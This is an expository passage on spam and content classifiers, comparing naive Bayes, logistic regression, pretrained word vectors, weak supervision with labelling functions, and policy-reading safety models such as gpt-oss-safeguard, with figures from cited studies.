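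Naive Bayes fails badly when a feature's meaning depends on another feature. Suppose legitimate messages have a greeting and text in the same language, either English or French, while spam mixes the two. A French greeting is then equally common in spam and legitimate mail, and so is a French text. Both log likelihood ratios are therefore zero, and more training mail won't change them. On an artificial problem with this structure and six irrelevant features, Domingos and Pazzani found that naive Bayes was right 46.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When they combined the two relevant features into one with four values, it was right every time. On the chess endgames, where Holte's single-feature rules also did badly, naive Bayes scored 88.0% and C4.5 scored 99.2%.

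Naive Bayes can fail where a simple count would succeed. Suppose a message is spam if it has at least 8 of 25 listed properties. A filter that gives each property one point and sets the threshold at 8 is always right. Domingos and Pazzani showed that naive Bayes, trained on every possible combination, would also block messages with 6 or 7 of the properties. Adding a suitable constant to naive Bayes's sum corrects this, which suggests choosing the threshold by testing it on mail already sorted into spam and non-spam.

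Joining the two most dependent features can make a naive Bayes classifier less accurate. In an artificial test with six features, it reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 90.1%, while joining the two least dependent features raised accuracy to 96.9% because the category depended on their combination. Someone trying to improve a naive Bayes filter should therefore look at the messages it gets wrong rather than at which words occur together.

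### How many examples each kind of classifier needs

Naive Bayes is a generative classifier: it models what the inputs of each category look like and then applies Bayes' rule. A discriminative classifier models only how to tell the categories apart. Logistic regression is the usual discriminative counterpart of naive Bayes. It calculates the same kind of weighted sum and converts it into a probability with the same formula as SpamAssassin's perceptron. Naive Bayes uses each word's counts to set that word's weight separately, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together until the outputs fit the labels as well as possible, so it can divide the weight between two words that always occur together.

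By 2001, most researchers preferred discriminative classifiers. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik had argued that one should solve a problem directly, without first solving a more general one, and a model of everything spam looks like is more general than a boundary between spam and legitimate mail. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) agreed that with unlimited training examples, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it finds the best possible weighted sum and naive Bayes also decides by a weighted sum. But they showed that naive Bayes may get close to its own final error rate with far fewer examples, so it can be more accurate when examples are scarce.

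In the proof, naive Bayes has 2n frequencies to estimate for n yes/no features, and the chance that a given frequency is off by more than a set amount shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. The number of examples needed to estimate all 2n accurately therefore grows only with log n, whereas the number needed for logistic regression grows in proportion to n. If a filter's vocabulary went from 10,000 words to 20,000, logistic regression would need twice as many examples but naive Bayes only about 8% more, assuming the simplest form of each relationship.

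Accurate frequencies are not enough, because many small errors could still change the sign of a sum that is close to zero. Ng and Jordan therefore needed further conditions, including that a fixed fraction of the features differ between the categories and that no feature be too rare or too common. Email vocabulary fits these conditions poorly, since most words are rare and many are equally likely in spam and legitimate mail. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a naive Bayes spam filter to learn quickly, but does not guarantee that it will.

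Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 datasets and found that it held "surprisingly well", with a few exceptions that they attributed mainly to small datasets. But Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, counted six of the 15 in which logistic regression had not shown the expected advantage with more examples. When they repeated the experiments, naive Bayes started ahead and then lost its lead on all eight datasets with continuous features, but on only three of the seven with discrete features. The presence of a word is a discrete feature, so the result for discrete features is more relevant to email.

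Xue and Titterington also ran simulations, in which they knew whether the data fitted a generative model's assumptions. When the data did, that model did best at every sample size they tried. When the data departed severely from the assumptions, logistic regression was generally better, and they found no convincing evidence that the generative models learned faster. They also pointed out that Ng and Jordan's comparison varied two things at once, because naive Bayes is generative and also assumes independence. A generative model without that assumption can behave differently.

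Another weakness was that the proof assumed logistic regression minimises the number of training errors. Real programs minimise a smoother measure because it is easier to compute. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved the same contrast, log n against n, for this smoother measure and for more than two categories. They then ran both classifiers on features computed by seven neural networks that others had trained on images. Naive Bayes approached its final error rate faster in every experiment, but it had a lower error than logistic regression at small sample sizes in only about half of them, because learning faster does not help if the final error rate is much worse.

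The original result remains standard, and *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) repeats it, concluding that naive Bayes should do better only when samples are small. Among spam filters, that fits a new user with a few dozen sorted messages better than a provider with millions. It may also fit the start of a new kind of spam, when only the latest messages show the change, however large the archive. All these results are for test examples from the same source as the training examples, so they don't show which classifier handles a change better. Still, naive Bayes is easy to keep up to date, since each newly labelled message only adds to the counts.

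### Words the filter has not seen

Word counts provide no evidence about a word that never occurred in the training collection. If the collection has equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, Laplace smoothing gives an unseen word the same frequency in both categories, so its log likelihood ratio is zero. But with 1,000 spam messages and 9,000 legitimate ones, the smoothed frequencies are 1/1,002 and 1/9,002, so any unseen word would count about 9 to 1 in favour of spam merely because the spam collection is smaller. A filter can avoid this by leaving unseen words out of the sum.

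Graham's value of .4 for unseen tokens has almost the same effect as leaving them out. It is so close to .5 that an unseen token is among the fifteen the filter uses only when the message has few telling ones. If spammers start to write "ref1nance", the token stays at .4 until it has occurred five times in messages that the user has marked as spam. Meanwhile, the filter has to rely on the other words and the headers. After the fifth occurrence, the token's value jumps to .99, and the factor it applies to the odds rises from two-thirds to 99. Graham was hopeful about statistical filters because an odd spelling becomes stronger evidence than the ordinary one as soon as the counts include it.

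Graham's 2003 version made the problem worse before making it better. He had begun to keep capital letters and exclamation marks, and to label tokens by where they occurred, such as the subject line. The number of distinct tokens in his table grew from about 23,000 to about 187,000. The new tokens were much more informative:

| Token | Spam probability in the 2003 filter |
|---|---|
| "FREE" in the subject line | .9999 |
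| "free!!" in the text | .9999 |
| "free" in the subject line | .9782 |
| "free!" in the text | .9199 |
| "FREE" in the text | .8747 |
| "free" in the text | .6546 |

The 2002 filter would have given all of these the same probability, .7602. But counting each form as a separate token leaves fewer occurrences of each, and a new message is more likely to contain a form that has no probability. A filter that counts them separately might have none for "free" with seven exclamation marks, even though it gives "free" with two a probability of .9999.

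Graham's remedy, called "degeneration", is to look up simpler forms of the unseen token. The filter removes exclamation marks, changes capitals to lower case and drops the label for the position, alone and in combination. It then uses whichever form has the probability furthest from .5. Graham lists 17 alternatives for "FREE!!!" in a subject line. One of them, "FREE" in the subject line, had a probability of .9999, the highest the filter allowed for most tokens, so the unseen form would get .9999 too.

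This gives the filter evidence about forms that never occurred in training, such as a word followed by any number of exclamation marks. The evidence comes from counts, but Graham chose to treat "FREE!!!" as a version of "free". He also noted a flaw in falling back from a word in the subject line to the plain word. The plain word's figure covers only its occurrences in the text and unmarked headers, when a figure for the word anywhere in a message would be more suitable. Choosing the most extreme alternative is also risky, because a form that has occurred only a few times can have an extreme probability by chance.

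Keeping capital letters also caused the worst of Graham's three false positives that month, an email from someone in Egypt written entirely in capitals. Many of the Nigerian scam emails were in capitals too, so the filter rated many of the words in this email as suspicious. The capitals were a single fact about the message, but the filter counted them again with each word, as it would a duplicated feature. Graham concluded that he needed to treat writing in capitals as one feature.

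Each of these repairs depends on someone noticing how forms are related. The 2003 fallback would match an unseen "REFINANCE!!" to "refinance", because Graham programmed it to ignore capitals and exclamation marks, but it could not match "ref1nance" to "refinance" or "refinance" to "remortgage".

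## The case for learning the features themselves

Nobody can list every pair of related words, such as "refinance" and "remortgage", that a filter would need to match. Advocates of neural networks therefore argue that the program should learn which features matter, as well as their weights, from raw input such as the words of a message or the pixels of an image.

### How a network builds a feature

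A network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, and often replaces a negative result with zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias)

The values of h in one layer are the inputs to the next. The last layer converts its sum into a probability with the same formula as SpamAssassin's perceptron. If negative results were not replaced with zero, the extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

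Two such units can solve the language problem on which naive Bayes did no better than guessing, where legitimate messages have a greeting and text in the same language and spam mixes French and English. Let x₁ be 1 if the greeting is French and x₂ be 1 if the text is French, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

| Greeting | Text | h₁ | h₂ | Final score, 6h₁ + 6h₂ − 3 | Probability of spam |
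|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | French | 0 | 0 | −3 | .05 |
| English | English | 0 | 0 | −3 | .05 |
| French | English | 1 | 0 | 3 | .95 |
| English | French | 0 | 1 | 3 | .95 |

Each unit detects one kind of mismatch, a feature that nobody supplied. Domingos and Pazzani had to join the two properties themselves to get the same effect.

Networks find such weights by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to the weights in earlier layers. If a unit feeds directly into the final sum and its own output is above zero, each of its incoming weights changes in proportion to

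error × outgoing weight × input

where the error is the correct answer minus the network's output. Suppose a network has a single unit and no biases. The unit's incoming weights are 0.2 for a French greeting and 0.1 for a French text, and its outgoing weight is 0.5. A spam message arrives with a French greeting and an English text. The network outputs .525, so the error is .475, and the greeting's weight rises by .475 × 0.5 to about 0.44. The text's weight stays at 0.1 because its input was 0. The outgoing weight rises too, to 0.595.

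The next message is legitimate and entirely in French. The network outputs 0.579 when the answer is 0, so both incoming weights fall by about 0.34, to 0.09 and −0.24. After only two messages, a French text lowers the unit's input and a French greeting raises it, as in h₁. Real training takes much smaller steps over many more messages, and it favours any feature that reduces the error on them, including shortcuts, which predict the category in the training data but fail when circumstances change.

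### What unlabelled text can teach

A few hundred labelled messages can't teach a network which words are alike, because most words never occur in them. A network can learn this in pretraining, an earlier round of training, usually on a large amount of unlabelled text. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) observed in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* that many language systems treated words as "atomic units", with no notion of similarity between them. They gave each word a vector, a list of numbers giving its position in a space, and adjusted the vectors so that they could be used to predict which words occur together.

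One method takes a word and predicts the words up to ten places away. The other predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors because those vectors have to predict similar neighbours. "Free" and "complimentary" both occur before "breakfast", "parking" and "trial", so a vector that predicts those neighbours for one word will also predict them for the other. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019), an introduction to the subject, points out that spellings can cluster in the same way. If "ref1nance" was common in the pretraining text, its vector may be close to that of "refinance". A spelling that a spammer invents later has no vector of its own, and many newer models would split it into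 fragments.

Mikolov and colleagues tested their vectors with puzzles such as finding the word that is to "small" as "biggest" is to "big". The program calculated vector("biggest") − vector("big") + vector("small") and looked for the word with the nearest vector, which should be "smallest". The method that predicts surrounding words solved 55% of the puzzles about meaning, such as matching capitals to countries, and 59% of those about grammar. Near misses and synonyms counted as wrong. The vectors had captured a good deal about how people use words, but solving these puzzles is a different task from recognising spam.

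### "Free", "meeting" and "complimentary"

A toy filter shows how closeness between word vectors can help a classifier. Its vectors have two numbers each, while real ones have hundreds. The filter has learned the weights (4, −4) from labelled mail, so a word at (a, b) scores 4a − 4b.

| Word | In the labelled mail? | Position | Score | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | Yes | (0.9, 0.1) | 3.2 | .96 |
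| meeting | Yes | (0.1, 0.9) | −3.2 | .04 |
| complimentary | No | (0.85, 0.15) | 2.8 | .94 |

No labelled message contained "complimentary", so a filter that counts words would have no evidence about it. In this filter, pretraining has placed the word close to "free", so it gets nearly the same score. If spammers switch from "free" to "complimentary", the filter can respond before anyone labels a new message.

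A hotel writes, "We confirm your booking. Enjoy a complimentary breakfast from 7." Suppose the filter adds up the scores of the words, and every word except "complimentary" has two equal coordinates and so scores 0. The email then scores 2.8, a probability of .94, which is above Graham's threshold of .9, so the filter blocks it. The word-count filter would have delivered this email because it had no data on "complimentary".

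Labelling the hotel's email as legitimate would not easily correct the mistake, because words that lie close together get about the same score when the weights are moderate. Giving "complimentary" a score of 0 while leaving "free" at 3.2 would require weights of (9.6, −54.4), which would turn tiny differences in position into large differences in score.

Giving each word a single vector also misses meanings that depend on a phrase. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) notes that word vectors cannot represent idioms whose meaning is not a combination of their words. In "Feel free to call me", "free" does not mean free of charge, but it has the same vector as it does in an advertisement. Newer networks compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it, so "complimentary" can have very different vectors in a booking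 confirmation and a prize offer. This helps only when the surrounding words differ. A fake confirmation can copy the hotel's wording exactly, and it is spam because the recipient never booked a room.

Some systems for sorting email have much the same design as the toy filter, with one vector for the whole message. *Argo* (2026), a paper on labelling business email by importance, describes a small network trained on fixed vectors from a pretrained model. The same vectors can serve many labels, which saves money. This worked well for yes/no labels, but quality dropped by more than 15% for labels with more than two values. *Argo* attributes the drop to very uneven categories and to how much emails vary.

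### Pretrained models and word counts when labels are scarce

If pretraining supplies knowledge about words, it should help most when there are few labels. *Tiny language models* (2025) tested this fairly cleanly by training the same small network, with and without pretraining, to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Both versions were about 99% accurate with 40,000 training examples per category, but with 100 per category the pretrained version was more accurate by up to 5.3 percentage points.

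*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares two classifiers on tasks such as sending a support request to the right department or rating its urgency. One is Laya, a pretrained network with about 400 million weights that reads a message together with a question and its possible answers. The other is logistic regression on counts of words and short strings of letters, with less weight on those that occur in many messages (TF-IDF). Both learned from the same examples and then classified 1,065 new ones.

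| Labelled examples | Laya | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | – |
| 143 | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| 564 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 85.9% |

With 143 examples, Laya scored about 21 points higher than the word-count model, which needed about 728 examples to match that score. With all 2,818, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A language model had written every message and label, including those in the test, so these results apply only to new messages of the same artificial kind. Laya could also answer most of the questions before it saw any of the examples, so its lead may come partly from earlier training on such questions as well as from unlabelled text.

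Results differed on real mail. For *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) used 722 Italian and English emails from one person's inbox, which the owner had labelled by type. He set aside 135 for testing and recorded his predictions before training the networks. With 50 labels, logistic regression on word counts identified the type of 68.1% of the test emails, compared with 49.3% for a pretrained network with 0.8 billion weights. With all 587 training emails, word counts scored 73.3%, the small network 74.1% and a larger one 76.7%. The larger network's lead over word counts amounts to four or five test emails.

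Lucca also trained the models to answer three yes/no questions, such as whether an email needed a reply. The word-count model had the highest average accuracy on these at every number of labels, and ended at 93.1%, against 90.4% and 89.9% for the networks. The networks did better on rare types of email. Only eight of the training emails were spam, and the word-count model never labelled anything as spam. The networks caught some in a few runs, but the test contained only two spam messages.

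Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) also found in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* that word counts worked better when labels were fewest. They compared a version of naive Bayes with DistilBERT, a small pretrained network. On product reviews and news topics, DistilBERT overtook naive Bayes at about 250 labels. It never did on 20 Newsgroups, where the task is to assign each message to one of 20 discussion groups. With more than 11,000 training examples, DistilBERT scored 67.2% there and naive Bayes scored 71.2%.

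The benefit of pretraining probably depends on how well the network can already do the task. Before training on the new labels, Laya answered 69.4% of Khan and Misri's questions correctly. Lucca's smaller network identified only 52.6% of the email types, less than the 58.5% it would have scored by always guessing the most common type, and fifty labels were not enough to make up for this weak start. Pretrained networks and word-count models also do not seem to tie as a rule when labels are plentiful. In a later test in *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), word-count models averaged 89.9% on six tasks and Laya averaged 84.2%, although two of the tasks were unlike those on which Laya had trained.

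### Sutton's argument, and what people still choose

The strongest historical evidence for learned features comes from images. Until about 2012, most image classifiers used features that researchers had designed, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch of a picture, and learned only how to weight them. SpamAssassin also combines hand-written features with learned weights. In 2012 a network that learned its features from pixels won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and within a few years such networks had replaced hand-designed features in most of the field.

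Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, throughout 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computing power have overtaken systems with built-in human knowledge. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. Sutton adds that the world is too complex for people to describe piece by piece, so researchers should build in only methods for discovering that complexity.

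The word vectors of Mikolov and colleagues fit his argument. The program solved 13.4% of the puzzles when they used 24 million words of text and 50 numbers per vector. It solved 50.4% with 783 million words and 600 numbers per vector, although nobody had added any knowledge about language.

Still, someone choosing a filter this year can't tell which one to install from a pattern across decades. Cheaper computing also doesn't produce more labelled mail from one person's inbox. Pretraining partly makes up for this by using computing to learn about words from unlabelled text, but Lucca's results suggest that this knowledge may not suit a particular inbox.

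Critics of the view reply that people still make choices, but at different points in the process. Even the image networks of 2012 were built to apply the same detector at every position in a picture, because their designers knew that the same object could appear anywhere. People also choose the pretraining text. On a task that involved several languages, Khan and Misri's word-count model scored 78.3% and Laya scored 74.5%, a difference they thought consistent with Laya's pretraining in English.

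People also choose the labels, and a network learns any mistakes in them. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones at random, Laya lost 3.4 points. When the wrong label was always the one Laya most often confused with the correct one, Laya lost 7.4 points. The word-count model lost 6.9 and 10.1 points, so pretraining gave some protection against bad labels.

These choices weaken the claim that learned features are independent of human judgement, though they do not refute Sutton, who expects people to design the learning method. A rule's author decides directly what "free" means for the filter, while a network's builder chooses the texts, examples and labels that will determine its meaning, and usually can't foresee the result.

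### Whether closeness follows the category

Pretraining places words close together when people use them in similar ways. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) tested how well this closeness predicts an item's category, using California's purchase records, where buyers had assigned each item one of 13,399 codes. Gupta, who works for a company that sells such classifiers, gave each new item the code of the closest item in the training data. For descriptions that had not occurred in training, the code was right 29.2% of the time when Gupta measured closeness with word counts and 34.8% with vectors from a pretrained network. Pretraining helped, but the closest item still had a different code about two-thirds of the time. The test was hard because buyers had often given identical descriptions different codes.

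For some tasks, pretraining may teach a model almost nothing about the category. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* tracked two language models as they trained on text. Their reading comprehension improved steadily, but their predictions of hospital outcomes from clinical notes stayed close to chance or below it. They learned to connect the notes to the outcomes only through further training on labelled cases.

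The evidence from new sources is also mixed. *Baszta* (2026) tested a pretrained safety classifier on Polish text from an outside collection, where it scored .496 and a word-count model scored .462. *Empirical Evaluation of Embedding Models in the Context of Text Classification* (2025) compared pretrained vectors with word counts on legal documents. The best vectors barely beat word counts within familiar cases but did lead on a new one.

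Advocates of learned features therefore need to show that closeness still predicts the category when conditions change. The network's vectors stay the same when senders change their behaviour. If spammers stop using "complimentary" but hotels keep using it, the word will stay close to "free", and the filter will keep blocking booking emails until someone retrains it. Spammers can also word a message so that its vector is close to those of legitimate messages, which makes it more likely to get past the filter.

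## The case for a written policy applied by a learned model

A network can learn from unlabelled text that "complimentary" often means "free", but not that a hotel's guests want its booking confirmations and don't want its advertisements. Someone has to decide which messages are unwanted. Supporters of written policies want a person to state that decision, as rules or in ordinary language, and a learned model to recognise the messages it covers. They argue that the policy changes more slowly than the messages do. Spam was unwanted promotion in 2002 and mostly still is, but spammers keep changing the wording.

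One way to build such a classifier is to train it on examples labelled by rules. Another is to give a language model the definition along with each message.

### Rules that label the training examples

Graham's rules failed on the last few percent of spam. Rules that only label training examples don't have to catch those messages, because a network trained on the labels can classify what the rules miss. Researchers call this weak supervision, because the labels take little work to produce and some are wrong. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which each rule is a short program, called a labelling function, that votes for a category or abstains.

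One of their tasks was to find statements in medical papers that a chemical causes a disease. A labelling function for this task looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It labels the pair "true" if the chemical comes first and "false" if the disease does, and abstains if the word isn't there. For email, a function might label a message "spam" when a link displays a bank's name but leads elsewhere, and abstain on all other mail.

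The functions sometimes disagree, so Snorkel estimates how often each one is right. It does this without any true labels, from how often the functions agree. Suppose three functions vote on the same messages and make their mistakes independently. Two of them, with accuracies a₁ and a₂, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If c stands for 2a − 1, which is 0 for a function that guesses and 1 for one that is always right, this becomes

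2 · P(agree) − 1 = c₁c₂

If the first and second functions agree on 74% of messages, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then c₁c₂ = .48, c₁c₃ = .32 and c₂c₃ = .24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = .64, so c₁ = .8 and the first function is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for the second and 70% for the third. The calculation assumes that the functions are right more often than wrong, because negative values of c would fit equally well. Snorkel fits one model to all the votes and abstentions together, but it also relies on the pattern of agreement.

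The estimates then determine how much each vote counts. If the first function votes "spam" and the other two vote "legitimate", the odds of spam are 9 / (4 × 2.33), a probability of about .49 when the categories are equally common. A majority vote would have labelled the message legitimate. Snorkel passes the probability to the network, so the message has little influence in either direction.

This is naive Bayes with the true category hidden, and it has the same weakness when evidence is duplicated. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten functions. Five always agree with each other and are right half the time, and the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the first five at 100% and of the other five at 50%. Snorkel therefore looks for functions with correlated votes and allows for the correlation.

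### Inputs on which no rule fires

Suppose the functions label many mortgage offers as spam because the offers contain "free quote". The same messages also mention lenders, monthly savings and falling rates. The network trains on the whole text, so it gives weight to those words too and can recognise an offer that doesn't mention a quote. SpamAssassin can train its naive Bayes filter in a similar way, on mail that its own rules have scored.

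Ratner and colleagues report an example from the medical papers: "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." All 33 functions abstained on it, but the network correctly identified magnesium as a cause of the disease.

Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that the classifier was right to flag, and recall is the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag.

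F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 200 spam messages arrive and a filter blocks 100 messages, 80 of them spam, its precision is .80, its recall is .40 and its F1 is .53. The plain average of precision and recall would be .60, but F1 is closer to the lower of the two. F1 ignores legitimate mail that the filter delivers, so a filter can't score well just because most mail is legitimate. It also gives precision and recall equal weight, which Graham would not have done.

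| Task | F1 of the functions' combined votes | F1 of the network trained on them | F1 of a network trained on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in research abstracts | 33.8 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain in patients' records | 74.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The network did better than the functions on three tasks and worse on the fourth. On the first two, both precision and recall rose. On chemicals and diseases, recall rose from 30.4% to 54.3% while precision fell from 52.3% to 38.8%. For every 1,000 true statements, the network found 239 more but also produced about 580 more false positives. That may be acceptable for a database that experts will check, but a spam filter with the same change in errors would be much worse than the rules used to train it.

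An experiment with X-rays shows most clearly that the network does more than copy the rules. The rules could run only on radiologists' written reports, but the network learned to classify the images themselves. It scored 72.0, compared with 76.2 for a network trained on hand labels, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

Ratner and colleagues also taught biomedical researchers to write functions for the married-couples task. After instruction, the researchers wrote functions for about two and a half hours, and their networks had an average F1 of 30.4. Networks trained on the labels a person could produce in seven hours averaged 20.9.

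### How well weak supervision has lasted

Later work has made these gains look smaller. Developers usually keep a few hundred correct labels for choosing a network's settings, and *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that training on those labels directly made much better use of them. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that on four of six older test collections, fewer than 200 hand labels were enough to match weak supervision. But most of those tasks had only a few categories. For sorting online banking queries into 77 types, it took more than 1,000 hand labels to match weak supervision with 209 keyword functions.

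Weak supervision therefore seems most useful when there are many categories or when only an expert can label the examples. Ordinary spam filtering has only two categories, and users label mail whenever they report a message.

It is also unclear how much the estimated accuracies help. Using them raised the network's score on all six of Ratner and colleagues' tasks, by 0.5 to 5.5 points over an unweighted average of the votes. But Zhang, Cai and colleagues used a simple majority vote by default, because earlier comparisons had found it one of the most consistent methods. That finding fits Dawes's results with equal weights.

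The method is still in use. *SALUS* (2026) combines labelling functions as Snorkel does to find wrong answers in a benchmark for database queries. Language models increasingly write the functions. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe that such functions often depend on single words. They added functions that use word statistics and pretrained vectors, which let them label 98.9% of examples on average. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) replaces the functions with a language model that judges each candidate in context. If a language model can label the training examples, it can also classify new inputs directly, although that usually costs more per input than running a small network.

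### A policy supplied with each message

Under weak supervision, a new definition requires new labelling functions, new labels and another round of training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that avoid this. Each takes a written policy and the content to classify, and outputs written reasoning followed by a verdict, though the stated reasons may not be the real ones. A developer who wants a different category edits the policy. An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from examples that people used it to label.

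The models have roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights. OpenAI trained both from general language models to label content under a supplied policy. They are open versions of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which was rewarded in training for matching the judgements of human experts. If the policies in such training vary enough, a model can't earn the reward by learning one fixed definition of harm, so it has to use the policy it receives.

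ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for each category and a few borderline examples. (ROOST develops open-source safety tools.) Early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone writing a policy therefore still supplies labelled examples, but only a few.

The guide's sample spam policy defines unsolicited promotion as "Promotion without user request or relationship". The invented refinancing email from the start of the report clearly fits this definition if it comes from a lender the recipient has never dealt with, because it advertises a product she didn't ask for.

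"New rates for homeowners, reply today" shares no words with the definition and scored 0 on the three-test filter. A language model has learned from other text how lenders advertise, so it can recognise the message as promotion even though nobody listed "rates" or "homeowners". The main attraction of this approach is that the policy's author has to describe the category but not the ways of expressing it.

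Suppose a hotel where the recipient stayed three years ago offers her a free night with her next booking. The offer is promotional and she didn't request it, but the definition doesn't specify whether one stay creates a relationship or how long a relationship lasts. Two models could reasonably reach opposite verdicts. The author can settle this by requiring a purchase within the past year. ROOST and OpenAI advise authors to avoid words like "generally" and "usually" and to send ambiguous cases to a person.

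Better wording in the policy doesn't help when the input lacks the necessary facts. The hotel's email may not mention when she last stayed, and the lender's email doesn't show whether she asked for a quote. A program would have to look up these facts and add them to the message. A hand-written rule can then check the date of the last purchase more reliably than a language model, and with less computation.

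### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models with Safety Reasoner, the general models they started from, and gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. In one test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if its label for every policy was right. The other tests used a moderation dataset OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a public collection of users' messages to a chatbot.

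| Model | All policies correct | F1 on the 2022 set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The policy training seems to have helped most when the model had to apply several policies at once. The larger model gained 13.8 points on that test, compared with about 2.5 on each of the others. But part of this difference may come from the scoring. A model that labelled each of five policies correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right 33% of the time. At 86% per policy, it would get all five right 47% of the time, so a gain of six points per policy would appear as a gain of 14.

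On the 2022 set and ToxicChat, gpt-oss-safeguard and gpt-5-thinking score too closely for either to be a clear winner. This shows that a fairly small model can apply a policy about as well as a much larger one.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a written policy is most attractive for a new category that has few examples. It also reports that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all the computing. In some areas OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner. An email provider could do the same by using naive Bayes to classify the easy messages.

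### Tests that change the policy

A model can score well on a familiar category without using the policy, because it may have learned from other text what people usually call spam or abuse. It would then give the same answers if someone changed the definition. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the same rules appeared in a different order. Li and colleagues were developing a competing model, and they did not test gpt-oss-safeguard.

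*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. For each conversation, a model had to name exactly the rules it broke. The first policy had about 16 rules that could be applied separately. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third expressed the same kind of policy in invented terms, much as a spam policy might call every promotion a "lantern" and define the term.

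| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| In invented terms | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Exceptions and conditions made gpt-oss-safeguard's accuracy collapse when it had the whole policy. Its accuracy hardly fell when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out. It could apply most rules but could not work out how 29 of them interacted. A developer can reduce this problem by splitting a long policy into separate questions, but must then run the model many times per message.

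The models had trouble with the invented terms even one rule at a time, which suggests that they depend heavily on the usual meanings of familiar words. But the third set of policies also had more exceptions and conditions than the second, so the terms may not explain the whole drop. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the correct answers. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the answers they checked, but even a few errors in the answer key matter in a test that allows no mistakes.

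Some errors resembled those of a keyword filter. GPT-5.5 sometimes decided that a chatbot had made a forbidden claim when the chatbot was only quoting or denying one. Training can target such errors. *SingGuard* (2026) edits the rules in its training examples, for instance by adding an exemption, and relabels the examples under the edited rules. A model that ignored the change would get the example wrong.

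Tests on real posts are more encouraging. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 1,000 random posts from the site. Adding detailed criteria and exceptions to the bare definitions roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that full policies worked better than bare definitions, even when a language model had drafted the policies from web searches.

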